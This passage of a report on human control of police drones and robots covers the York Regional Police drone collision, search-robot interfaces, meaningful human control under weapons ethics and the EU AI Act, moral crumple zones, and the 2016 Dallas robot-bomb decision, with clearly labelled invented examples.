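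A crew also needs to know who can refuse an order. In Denver, no one, whatever their rank, may order a flight that the operator thinks is unsafe or against policy. This helps because an excited commander may see only the suspect on the screen, while the operator can also see the wind warning. But the rule works only if the operator has enough attention left to notice the danger.

### The York Regional Police collision

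On 10 August 2021, a police drone collided near Toronto with a light aircraft that was coming in to land. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A21O0069* describes how the drone pilot and everyone around him failed to notice the approaching aircraft.

Shortly after noon, York Regional Police asked their air support unit for video of an operation involving a potentially armed person. The site was 1.2 nautical miles (2.2 kilometres) from Toronto/Buttonville airport, under the approach to a runway. The pilot drove there and launched a drone at 12:32. With the drone already in the air, he asked a group of officers nearby whether somebody would watch it. One agreed, but the pilot didn't brief him. For 16 minutes the pilot searched where the commander, standing nearby, told him to look, and then he landed the drone to change its batteries.

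He launched the drone again at 12:56, climbed to 400 feet and hovered there so that officers could follow the operation on a television mounted on his vehicle. About a minute later, a Cessna 172 with an instructor and a student on board announced by radio that it was joining the circuit to land. At 13:01, after the drone had hovered for more than two minutes, the Cessna hit it at about 65 knots (120 kilometres an hour). The Cessna's pilots thought they had hit a bird, and they landed safely. The collision damaged the Cessna's engine cowling and destroyed the drone, but nobody was hurt.

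During the second flight, the drone's pilot had six jobs:

- controlling the drone
- watching its video
- listening to the police radio, including the officers carrying out the operation
- listening to a separate radio for aircraft
- following the conversation around the television and answering questions
- keeping in touch with the observer

The Board concluded that the drone pilot had probably become "task saturated", meaning that he had more tasks than he could do to an acceptable standard. He didn't recall hearing anything on the aircraft radio during either flight, and he didn't hear the Cessna coming. He also didn't recall any continuing communication with the observer, who was watching the television for much of the time and didn't know he was supposed to keep the drone in sight. An aircraft at 65 knots covers a kilometre in 30 seconds, so a trained observer facing the right way would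 probably have had some time to warn the pilot.

The equipment could not replace an observer. The drone pilot's screen could warn of aircraft that broadcast their position, but the Cessna had no such transmitter. The television showed only the camera's picture, without the drone's altitude. The Cessna's pilots were watching for other aircraft, but the drone was small and dark, appeared almost motionless from their cockpit, and had buildings behind it.

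The Board found four causes or contributing factors. The Cessna's pilots didn't know about the drone and didn't see it. The observer had not been trained or briefed. The drone's pilot was probably overloaded. As a result, nobody recognised the danger before the collision. Canadian rules define a visual observer as a trained crew member, but York's policy required only that the observer belong to a police service.

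The Board treated two other failings as risks for future flights, not as causes of this collision. The pilot relied on memory instead of the written checklist, and he flew in controlled airspace without authorisation. He knew he needed authorisation but felt the operation was urgent, and he had seen and heard no aircraft nearby. Authorisations took nine hours on average in 2022, and the system couldn't give police requests priority at the time of the collision. When investigators later requested a flight at the same place and height, air traffic control refused and told them to apply again for 100 feet. The Board couldn't determine how air traffic control would have answered a request on the day of the collision.

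Near an airport, the drone's software normally prompts the pilot to confirm that the flight is authorised. This could have reminded him, but the manufacturer had removed the prompt from York's drones at the force's request. Police may have good reason to override such a prompt in an emergency. They could do so with one tap that also records the reason, and the pilot would still see that the drone was under a landing path.

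York's helicopter crews already divided the work better, with a civilian pilot flying while a tactical flight officer handled the camera and talked to officers on the ground. When the unit began using drones in 2018, it trained the tactical flight officers to fly them in addition to their existing duties. The drone was much simpler to fly than a helicopter, but the police radio, the camera and questions from colleagues took just as much attention.

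After the collision, the force added a risk assessment before flights, updated its checklist, gave observers a card explaining their duties and required an observer on every operational flight. These changes deal with the observer's role more than the pilot's workload, and the Board mentions none that would relieve the pilot of operating the camera or answering colleagues' questions. Someone beside the television could have answered the questions, and the observer should have stood where he couldn't see the screen.

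Drones that fly from docks usually have no observer beside them, so they depend more on detection equipment. Equipment that can detect an aircraft such as a Cessna still helps only if the pilot notices its alert, and a pilot with six tasks could miss it.

### What officers want for missing-person searches

Searches for missing people require communication for hours, often across several teams. For *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (February 2026), Zhou, Twardy and colleagues discussed these searches in focus groups with eight police officers from five agencies in Virginia. The study also covers how a small fleet of inexpensive ground robots might help, but the researchers did not test any robots.

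The officers start with a profile of the missing person. Most of their urban cases involve children, older people with dementia or people with mental health conditions. An officer fills in a standard form, and detectives then have up to two hours to find out more, such as where the person often goes. The officers combine this with a reference book on how different groups of lost people behave. They expect many people with dementia to hide in places like back gardens or to walk along pavements, and children to stay near familiar places or be drawn to water.

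The commander then divides up the search, starting from the place where someone last saw the missing person. Some searches go from one likely place to another, others cover zones on a map, and others follow lines such as pavements and creeks. One officer described searching an inner ring first and moving outwards as time passes. Teams report clues and places where they found nobody, and the commander changes the plan after each round of reports.

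Shared awareness most often becomes hard to maintain during these changes. The commander has to redraw zones, move teams and revise assumptions about where the person was last seen, while making sure that every team has the latest plan. Meanwhile, the searchers are getting tired, and the missing person may walk into an area they have already searched. Witnesses can also mislead them by confusing colours such as blue and green. The agencies piece together the plan from separate mapping tools, paper references and radio messages.

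Based on these discussions, Zhou and colleagues propose a shared map for people and robots. It would show zones, important places, each team's and robot's task, and the areas they have already searched. A commander could draw a route on the map or give a short command such as "re-scan this sidewalk segment". The robots would do repetitive work, such as rechecking a path, without anyone steering them, so officers could spend more time interviewing relatives.

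Short commands need the same safeguards as the spoken drone commands described earlier. In another of the researchers' examples, "send one unit to PoD B", "PoD" means a point of danger, such as a pond. "Unit" could mean a robot or two officers, and only the officers can pull a child out of the water. Before sending the order, the software should show on the map which one it has chosen.

The map also has to distinguish where a robot has been from what it has seen. If a robot drives along a pavement past a tall hedge and the software marks the whole street as searched, the teams may never check the gardens behind the hedge. If the missing person has dementia and hides in gardens, those are the most important places to search. Different shading for "passed", "seen by camera" and "checked by a person" would show where the search has gaps.

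Zhou and colleagues say that software suggesting a change to the plan should show what would change, which evidence prompted the suggestion and what remains uncertain. The commander can then accept, edit or reject it, and the system records who approved the change and when. The invented entries below show what such a record might contain.

| Time | Change | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Approved by |
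|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14 | Robot 2 searches the canal path again | Neighbour saw a man in a blue coat there at 19:50 | The coat may have been green | Incident commander |
| 20:31 | Team B moves from the park to the bus station | Team B found nobody in the park | Thick shrubs in the north corner | Incident commander |

A record like this would help a new commander take over and let an inquiry examine the decisions later. It should also include the suggestions the commander rejected, because without them nobody can judge how good the software was. To limit the work, the software can fill in the time and evidence, leaving only the approval to the commander.

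The study gives a useful picture of how these officers work, but it is weaker evidence about robots. The researchers presented an example robot fleet and its interface before the discussion, which may have influenced what the officers asked for. They took notes instead of recording the sessions, and much of the proposed interface is their own interpretation. One officer said that "even small reductions in workload matter", but it is still unknown whether robots would reduce the workload, since someone also has to transport them, charge them and free them when they get stuck.

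### Talking to people through a robot

A loudspeaker lets police talk to people without approaching them. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Chula Vista's police used drones to broadcast health advice to homeless encampments (Axios, *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones*, 2024). This can work for a simple announcement, but when police give an order such as "come out with your hands up", they need to know whether the person heard and understood it. Someone who doesn't respond may be defiant, but may also be deaf, speak another language or hear only the drone's rotors.

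Two-way audio lets the person answer, but delays can disrupt the conversation. The International Telecommunication Union advises keeping the delay in each direction below 150 milliseconds where possible and no higher than 400. With longer delays, people start talking over each other. A frightened person may take a second's silence as hesitation, and an officer may take it as refusal. The operator could mention the short delay at the start, and the control unit could show when the other person's words are still arriving.

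Robots can help start a negotiation by carrying a phone or loudspeaker to someone officers can't safely approach. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites a trial in which a police tactical unit used a mobile robot with a camera and siren for five months and judged it suitable for hostage negotiation. This was the unit's opinion after using the robot, rather than the result of a comparison with negotiators who used a phone or spoke through a door.

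New software from BRINC is meant to keep the rest of the team informed. According to a product announcement in Police Magazine, it records negotiators' calls, transcribes them live with AI, and provides messaging and drone video. A transcript helps a commander who joins late, but a small error can reverse its meaning. If the software transcribes "I won't come out" as "I want to come out", officers may relax at the wrong moment. The negotiator should confirm any statement that would change the plan, and others should be able to replay the recording.

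Remote conversation may also make it harder to build trust. The National Science Foundation (2020) gave the University of Alabama $150,000 to begin designing a remotely controlled social robot for dangerous police encounters. *Mitigating Risks in Future Police Work through Social Telerobotic Communication* starts from the premise that existing remote technology disrupts communication and gets in the way of empathy, partly because of a sense of physical and mental isolation. This premise is a reason for doing the research, not a finding from it. It remains unclear whether a face on a robot's screen calms people more than a good negotiator's voice on a phone.

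The control unit should make clear who can hear the operator. An operator may be talking to a commander on one channel and to a suspect on another, and could broadcast the plan through the robot's loudspeaker if the wrong channel is open. The safest design is a button that the operator has to hold down to speak through the robot, with a large message reading "People at the scene can hear you". Only one person should speak to the suspect at a time, because the suspect can't obey both an operator who says "stay where you are" through the robot and an officer at the door who shouts "come here".

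People at the scene need to know who is speaking through the robot. An officer can begin by giving their name and police force, and a robot with a screen can show the officer's face. If the operator changes, the new operator should say so, because someone who has talked to one officer for an hour may feel tricked when an unfamiliar voice answers. If software generates the voice or chooses the words, the robot should say so.

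Bystanders find it even harder to tell whether a robot is recording. King and colleagues found that some US police forces recorded their drones' outward flights but stopped on the way back, while others let the operator decide when to start. A drone passing over a garden looks the same whether or not it is recording. Patrol robots can show a light and a written notice, but these are too small to see on a drone at 200 feet. For drones, a public flight record that gives the recording times may be more useful. A light could also reveal a robot's position during an armed siege. If police switch it off for that reason, the operator's screen should show this, so that the operator remembers to turn it back on before the next patrol.

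### How bystanders react

A robot's behaviour can affect how people feel about it. In 2010 the roboticists Cindy Bethel and Robin Murphy reported an experiment in which 128 people encountered rescue robots in a dark, mock disaster site. Participants found the robots calmer and friendlier when the robots expressed emotion through cues such as movement. The participants were playing victims whom the robots had come to help. Somebody hiding from the police may react differently, and a friendly manner could mislead a person about why the robot is there.

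Reactions to real police robots have often been negative. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) describes residents of several US cities who objected to the robots' cost and possible danger, and found their futuristic appearance frightening. One critic called a robot "another danger for Black & Latino residents". Police had not involved the affected communities in developing the robots, and did not always answer requests for information about what the robots were for. The paper also cites research in which women were less receptive than men to the idea of police robots on patrol.

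The same paper reports that people tend to view a robot more positively when they are familiar with it and it behaves as they expect. This suggests that police should demonstrate a robot before they use it, explain what it can do and let residents ask questions. But familiarity won't settle an objection to surveillance, and someone who understands how a robot records may dislike it more. A patrol robot should at least have a button that connects a passer-by to an officer, and that officer's screen should show where the robot is, why it is there and whether it is recording.

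## What meaningful human control requires of an interface

A person has meaningful human control over a robot when they understand the situation, can change the outcome and have to answer for it. An officer who responds when a passer-by presses the button on a patrol robot may lack this control, because they may have had no say in what the robot has just done. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, but people now use it in many other contexts, as Veluwenkamp (2022) notes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. The concept can serve as a basis for listing what a police robot's control unit has to provide.

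### Where the idea comes from

The British campaign group Article 36 first used the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report, according to *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015). *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper by Roff and Moyes for diplomats at United Nations talks in Geneva in 2016, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, isn't really in control. If the second premise is right, adding a person and a button to a system is not enough to provide meaningful control.

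Roff and Moyes then list what strengthens control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate. A person has to start the action while that information is still relevant, and there must be a way to intervene in time. Identifiable people also have to face consequences for what they do or fail to do. Designers should plan for real users, who in policing may include an officer at the end of a night shift, rather than an ideal user in a laboratory.

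Roff and Moyes also want human judgement in each attack. Approving a campaign doesn't give a general control over every attack in it, because the general doesn't know the circumstances of each one.

### Responding to reasons and tracing back to a person

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. According to this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons, so that a strong enough reason would have changed what they did. The process must also be their own, which excludes cases such as brainwashing. The paper extends both requirements to whole systems of people and machines.

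Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts in its environment. They illustrate a failure with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its test pictures but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. To find such a fault, testers must ask what the system would do if the facts were different. If police software looks for a suspect in a red jacket, a first test with a few volunteers and one jacket can check whether it still finds the "suspect" without the jacket and whether it flags somebody else who wears it.

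Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The result is a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.

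Police robots could produce the same gap. A manufacturer's engineers may know that their tracking software mixes up people in similar clothes, while the pilot who will have to explain a wrongful stop does not. The control unit could display "May mix up people in similar clothes" whenever the pilot starts the tracker.

People can also be responsible for harm because of an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be incapable of avoiding a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. If an operator can't prevent harm because the system gives them no way to, the fault may lie with its designers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators should check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this check possible. A police pilot could do this at the start of a shift by rejecting a planted false match and pressing the stop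 button.

Control in this sense doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack is to blame because they are in control. A police chief who sends drones to follow peaceful protesters could also be fully in control of the drones.

### Three jobs for the human

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), base the requirements for control on three roles the human has. As a safeguard, the person must catch errors that the machine misses. In tests designed to fool it, for example, image software has mistaken turtles for rifles, a mistake few people would make. As the one held responsible, the person must know enough about the attack for a court to establish intent or knowledge if it turns out to be a crime. As a moral agent, the person must make the decisions that affect someone's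 life, body or property, because a machine can't grasp the moral weight of those decisions.

The need for a moral agent is the most disputed reason for human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the philosopher Susanne Burri, who compares an autonomous weapon to a lion, which shows no disrespect for the prey it hunts. They reply that her comparison reduces a decision about a human life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. Designers of police interfaces don't have to settle this dispute, because a human who serves as a safeguard and bears responsibility already needs good information and the power to act.

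### What changes when the idea moves to policing

In war, soldiers may attack enemy combatants because of the side they are on. Police may generally use force only in response to what a person is doing, and everyone they film is a civilian, including the suspect. Even software that perfectly sorted people into legitimate and illegitimate targets would therefore not show an officer whether a person's actions justify force.

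Miller (2025) argues that some autonomous weapons that a human can override may be acceptable in war. He assumes, without arguing for it, that lethal autonomous weapons are unacceptable for law enforcement in an orderly country at peace. The differences between war and policing support this assumption.

Most police robots carry no weapon, and the rules for armed robots need separate treatment. But an unarmed drone can still contribute to a chase, a search at gunpoint or hours of unjustified surveillance. Police can also often wait, unlike soldiers under missile attack. If it is unclear who has gone into a house, officers may be able to surround it and keep watching. An interface should therefore require an immediate decision only when there is a good reason for the deadline.

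Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard for all weapons and instead propose rules that set the minimum level of human control according to what a weapon does, where it operates and how it works. The rules use five levels of human control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, these deal only with choosing and attacking a target. The police examples in the table are added here for comparison.

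| Level | Weapon | Police drone that follows people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and attacks | The pilot finds and follows a person by hand |
| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a human chooses | Software outlines everyone who fits the description, and the pilot picks one or nobody |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve | Software proposes one person and waits for approval |
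| 4 | Software selects and attacks, but a human can override it | The drone starts following someone, and the pilot can cancel |
| 5 | Software attacks within goals set beforehand | The drone follows anyone who fits, without asking |

By default, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2. They would accept level 4 only for defence against objects, such as incoming missiles, and would rule out level 5 except within extremely narrow limits. For weapons aimed at people, level 3 might be enough in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas, but not on city streets.

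A police force could write its own rules in the same form. If the software affects only the drone's flight, for example by steering it around a crane, a pilot who can override it is enough. If the software singles out a person, the pilot must make the choice. Level 2 has an advantage over level 3 here, because a pilot who sees four people outlined has to compare them, while one who sees a single proposal may just accept it.

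### Features that a police force can check

The theories overlap enough to support a list of features. The checks in this table are suggestions and don't come from an official standard.

| Feature | Question | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | Can the operator see the evidence for and against the software's suggestion? | After an exercise, operators explain why the software flagged someone and what didn't fit |
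| Time to judge | Is there enough time to understand the scene and check the suggestion? | Compare the deadline with the time that operators need on a busy shift |
| Real option to refuse | Does refusing change what happens? | Reject a match and see whether the drone stops following |
| Working stop | Does the robot reach a safe state quickly? | Press stop in every mode, including over a weak link |
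| Named decision-maker | Does everyone know who decides? | Ask each person on the call separately and compare the answers |
| Log | Can an outsider reconstruct what the operator saw? | Someone who wasn't there writes an account from the log alone |

An interface can easily seem to let a pilot refuse when it doesn't. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, by which a person controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, giving a certain order would bring it about and it would not happen without that order. Suppose a pilot presses "reject" and the drone stops following a man, but two seconds later the software flags him again and the drone resumes. The pilot doesn't control whether the drone follows the man, even though the button works. A rejection should therefore remain in force until the pilot withdraws it or new evidence appears.

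Naming a decision-maker is harder when several people contribute. Miller describes a military drone strike in which analysts identify the target, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. In his view, each is responsible for their own action, and all are jointly responsible for the result. If nobody is clearly responsible for part of the work, an organisation can redesign the roles so that somebody is. On a police call, the control unit could show "Identification: PC Khan. Decision to stop: Sgt Reid". Without this display, the sergeant may assume the constable has checked the man's face, while the constable assumes the sergeant will.

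### Eight seconds to decide

In this invented case, a shopkeeper reports a robbery by a man with a dark jacket, a red rucksack and white shoes. A drone arrives, and its software flags a man with a dark jacket and a red rucksack. He is a student on his way home, and his shoes are black. He is 12 metres from an underground station entrance and walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, so the drone will lose sight of him in 8 seconds. The control unit displays "Suspect found. Send officers to stop him?"

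The pilot has been busy with another drone. She needs 11 seconds to judge the match: 5 to work out which street this is and which man the software has flagged, and 6 to check him against the description. At the deadline she is only halfway through the check and hasn't reached the shoes. If she presses "yes", her approval is nominal, because it adds almost nothing to the software's judgement. The log will still show that a human confirmed the match.

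Miller distinguishes between being physically able to override a weapon and being able in practice to do so on the basis of an informed, reasonably reliable judgement, and the pilot has only the physical ability.

An operator can have meaningful control even when the deadline is short. Horowitz and Scharre argue that this can be true of a fighter pilot who has only seconds to decide whether to fire, even if the enemy aircraft is visible only on sensors. The pilot has probably been following the encounter and already knows the rules for firing, so has less left to judge. The hypothetical times below show how preparation could also help the police pilot.

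| Arrangement | Regain the picture | Check the man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 5 s | 6 s | 11 s |
| The description appears beside the live video | 5 s | 4 s | 9 s |
| The same, with the man and the street marked on a map | 3 s | 4 s | 7 s |
| Another officer has been watching this drone throughout | 0 s | 6 s | 6 s |

Only the last two arrangements meet the deadline, and the 7-second one barely does. If these are averages, many individual decisions will take longer than 8 seconds. A force should therefore compare the deadline with a measure of its slower decisions, such as the time within which 95 out of 100 are complete.

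The control unit combines the decision to keep filming the student with the decision to have officers stop him, and it may be better to separate them. Filming him for a few more seconds is easy to reverse, but a stop isn't. The drone could keep him in view while the officers see "Possible match, not checked", and the pilot could decide about the stop once she has finished checking. The drone should also quit following him after a set time, perhaps 30 seconds, unless the pilot confirms that it should continue. Otherwise, it could follow an innocent man home.

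If the pilot doesn't answer in time, the software should treat that as a refusal. Some real robbers will then escape into the station, and a force has to accept some of these escapes if it wants the pilot's approval to be meaningful.

### What the log has to show

After a wrongful stop, a court or complaints body will want to know what the pilot knew when she approved it. These entries continue the invented case.

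| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:03:00 | Alert appears for drone 2. The pilot has drone 1's video enlarged |
| 14:03:02 | The pilot enlarges drone 2's video |
| 14:03:08 | The pilot presses "yes" |
| 14:03:41 | Officers stop the student |

The last two log entries alone would suggest that a person had considered the match and made a mistake. The first two show that she had the right video in front of her for just six seconds, after dealing with something else.

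The log should include a recording of the pilot's screen, because the drone may store sharp video while sending her a compressed version that arrives late. An investigator who watches the stored video on a large monitor, already knowing that the man was innocent, will notice the black shoes at once and may conclude that the pilot was careless. The log should also include the video delay, the software's version and settings, and the suggestions that people rejected, as in the record of search plans described earlier.

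The manufacturer shouldn't be the only party able to read the log, because it has an interest in the outcome of an inquiry. Logs contain video of bystanders, so a force should delete routine recordings after a fixed period and keep those connected with a stop, an injury or a complaint.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has turned some of these requirements into law. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems, including their "human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system in a safe state. For a drone, a safe state usually means hovering or landing on clear ground, because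 cutting the motors would make it fall.

Article 14 has counterparts to most of the features in the earlier table, but it doesn't specify how much time an overseer needs. A manufacturer could supply a working reject button and an alert that leaves 8 seconds to use it, although it would be hard to call such oversight effective. The article itself also doesn't require a record of what the operator saw.

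Article 14 applies only to uses the Act classes as high-risk. On a police robot, the clearest example is remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a drone's video with a watch list. The Act separately bans police from doing this live in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people. The high-risk category also covers AI safety components in certain regulated products and some other police software, such as tools that assess the reliability of evidence.

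Planning a route or detecting a person in a garden doesn't identify anyone, so it isn't remote biometric identification. The software in the robbery case probably isn't covered on this ground either, because it matched a jacket and a rucksack. But its error would have the same consequences for the student as a wrong face match.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The operator can be one of them, and the system can record both checks automatically.

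The benefit depends on the two people judging each match separately. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). If one person just agrees with the other, the figure stays at 20 per cent. The control unit should therefore hide each answer until both people have given theirs. Requiring two confirmations also increases wrong rejections. If each person wrongly rejects 10 per cent of correct matches, the pair will reject 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The second check does not save time either, since two people working in parallel take as long as the slower one.

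Police may not have to carry out this check, because the requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption could remove the safeguard from cases in which a wrong match leads to an arrest, though it isn't automatic. It is easier to justify when a lone officer may have found a kidnapped child than in a routine search for a shoplifter, when a colleague could check the match within a minute. Overseers must be able to override and stop the system even where the exemption applies.

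The duties in Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027. European police forces will probably still be using some of the control units they buy now when the duties begin, so they could write the requirements into their contracts. The Act doesn't bind police in Britain or the United States.

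### Whether the term is too vague

Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase that only shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means. Their suggested definition requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to act lawfully. It also requires proper design, testing and training to ensure effective control.

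Roff and Moyes reply that the word "meaningful" marks work that remains to be done. In their view, how much control is enough is partly a political choice. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the term's ambiguity has helped states with different positions discuss the subject.

That defence of the term works in diplomacy but not in a purchase contract. If a police force specifies that a drone system "shall ensure meaningful human control", it has nothing to test on delivery. It could instead require that its own pilots, on a simulated busy shift, reject at least nine out of ten planted false matches before the deadline. People would still disagree about whether nine is enough. They may also disagree about which reasons the system should respond to, such as whether graffiti justifies following a teenager across town. An interface can't settle that.

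### A human who is there to take the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania switched off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much cooling water. They had inferred the water level from a tank that stayed full because the control room didn't show it directly, but early headlines blamed human error.

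In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. One pilot raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died, and American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

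Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled in self-driving mode. Media coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who had been looking down.

Elish doesn't argue that these operators made no mistakes. Her cases are famous accidents that illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often such blame occurs. She also writes more about public perception in the United States than about legal liability. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software errors gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, months of investigation had already placed the fault with the manufacturer. This suggests that a police force should secure and examine its logs before it comments on an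 operator's conduct.

The pilot with 8 seconds to decide is in a moral crumple zone, because she can be blamed for errors she has no real control over. Removing her would leave nobody to catch the software's errors, so it is better to give her real control or relieve her of the blame. If a police force's own tests show that pilots can't check a match in time, the force shouldn't discipline a pilot for failing to check it. Responsibility then lies with whoever set the deadline or ignored the tests, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows.

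How a police force tests equipment can also shift blame onto operators. Elish points out that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the takeover then fails, only the pilot can be at fault. A police force can avoid this by scoring the operator and the software together, for example by the share of false matches that lead to a stop.

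### When a veto is enough

*Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) compares three ways to limit a weapon's autonomy. Under "boxed" autonomy, people set the area, time and type of target in advance, and the weapon acts alone within those limits. A police equivalent would be a drone that follows anyone who leaves a certain building in the next hour. The situation can change after activation, for example if a visiting neighbour walks out with a pram.

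"Denied" autonomy leaves every choice of target to a human, which would rule out missile defences that few people object to. Under "supervised" autonomy, the machine acts and a human can veto its choices. That can be acceptable for a missile defence in a fixed position, with few civilians nearby and somebody constantly watching. But Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that supervision becomes a formality as machines get faster, and that automation bias is worse when a person's only role is to cancel what a machine has already decided.

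Miller is more willing to accept a veto, but he normally requires enough time and information for a sound judgement on each occasion. He makes an exception for a mass attack, where a single decision to let the weapon respond may have to cover many targets. Police searching a street for one suspect don't face anything comparable.

As with launching a drone, the choice between a veto and prior approval depends partly on what happens when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose a pilot supervising several drones misses 30 per cent of prompts. With a veto, the software acts on at least 30 per cent of its false matches, because nobody cancels them. With prior approval, it acts on none of the false matches in the missed prompts, but it also fails to act on 30 per cent of the correct ones. A veto is still better for steering around a crane, because a drone that waits for approval may crash. Sending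 officers to stop someone should require prior approval.

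## Using force through a robot

Prior approval matters most when a command could injure or kill someone. US police have used a robot to kill only once, in Dallas in July 2016, according to the Policing Project, a policing-reform group founded at New York University's law school. The officers involved have since described that night in detail.

### The decision in Dallas

On the evening of 7 July, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army veteran, ambushed police near the end of a peaceful protest. He killed five officers and wounded nine more, along with two civilians. Police cornered him around a bend in a hallway on the second floor of a college. In Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush* (2026), the negotiator, Larry Gordon, recalls talking to him for four hours from about 30 feet (9 metres) away.

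The plan to use a robot came from Jeremy Borchardt, the tactical officer who used explosives to get through doors and walls. As Thompson (2020) describes in *Standoff*, he had already put another robot in the hallway as a sentry. Its camera sent video to a handheld monitor, so the officers could move farther back and still have a second or two of warning if Johnson came out.

The team considered several other ways to end the standoff. Tear gas might have brought Johnson out shooting, and many officers had no gas masks. Firing heavy rifles through the wall meant guessing where he was, in a building that might still contain students and teachers. A robot could have carried a shotgun, but it moved so slowly that he could have disabled it first. WFAA (2021), a Dallas television station that reconstructed the night from interviews and police video, reports that officers also rejected entering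 through the ceiling. They thought waiting was unsafe because Johnson could charge at them and his bullets went through the walls.

Borchardt's sergeant, Josh Hertel, at first refused to consider the explosive. He feared that the blast would injure officers in the confined space and that Johnson might escape if they moved back far enough to be safe. Borchardt replied that their orders let them use any available weapon once deadly force was justified. "That doesn't mean we have to shoot the guy," he said. Hertel relented but told the team to consult an explosives expert.

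Police chief David Brown approved the plan. He told reporters that he had asked how much explosive the team would use and said "Don't bring the building down", according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). By his own account, he gave no other guidance, and his officers improvised the idea in 15 or 20 minutes. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* (2016) reports that the force's training materials for the robot consisted of seven slides from 2003, and nothing in them suggested that anyone had planned for such a use.

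Borchardt knew the equipment, Hertel knew the risk to the team, and Brown had the authority. Gordon probably knew most about whether Johnson would surrender, but WFAA doesn't describe him as having a say in the decision. Gordon later told Police1 that the decision was right, because the situation was becoming more volatile and Johnson had come to die.

### What the operator saw and what review followed

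Borchardt drove the robot down the hallway and watched Johnson through its camera. Police had told Johnson that the robot was carrying a phone. Johnson crouched with his rifle raised, then almost lay down as the robot came closer. Borchardt told WFAA five years later that he thought Johnson was expecting officers to attack from behind the robot. People also lie down to surrender. The raised rifle made that unlikely, but an operator might not be able to tell the difference if the picture were blurred or the rifle were out of view.

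The story about the phone helped the robot get close, but it may make future negotiations harder. Police also use robots to deliver real phones, and a barricaded person who has heard about Dallas has a reason to refuse one.

Johnson refused to give his name, but police knew he was the gunman because he had fired at the officers in the hallway, not because of what the camera showed. KUT reports that Brown said they also knew from the negotiation, "because he was asking us how many did he get". Police knew less about who else was in the building. Two students who had hidden there overnight were still inside when the explosive went off, and police brought them out the next morning.

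Borchardt pressed the trigger twice and nothing happened. As he pressed it a third time, a colleague pressed a backup trigger, and the explosion killed Johnson. Until then, Borchardt could not tell whether the device had failed or would go off late.

The district attorney presented the case to a grand jury, as her office does with all police shootings. The grand jury declined to bring charges in January 2018, according to KERA News (2018). A grand jury considers whether there is enough evidence of a crime, not whether the controls were adequate or another plan might have worked. Police released most of the video only in 2021, although WFAA had asked for the investigation file in October 2018 and the state's attorney general had ruled in its favour.

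### Gas, noise and a magnet

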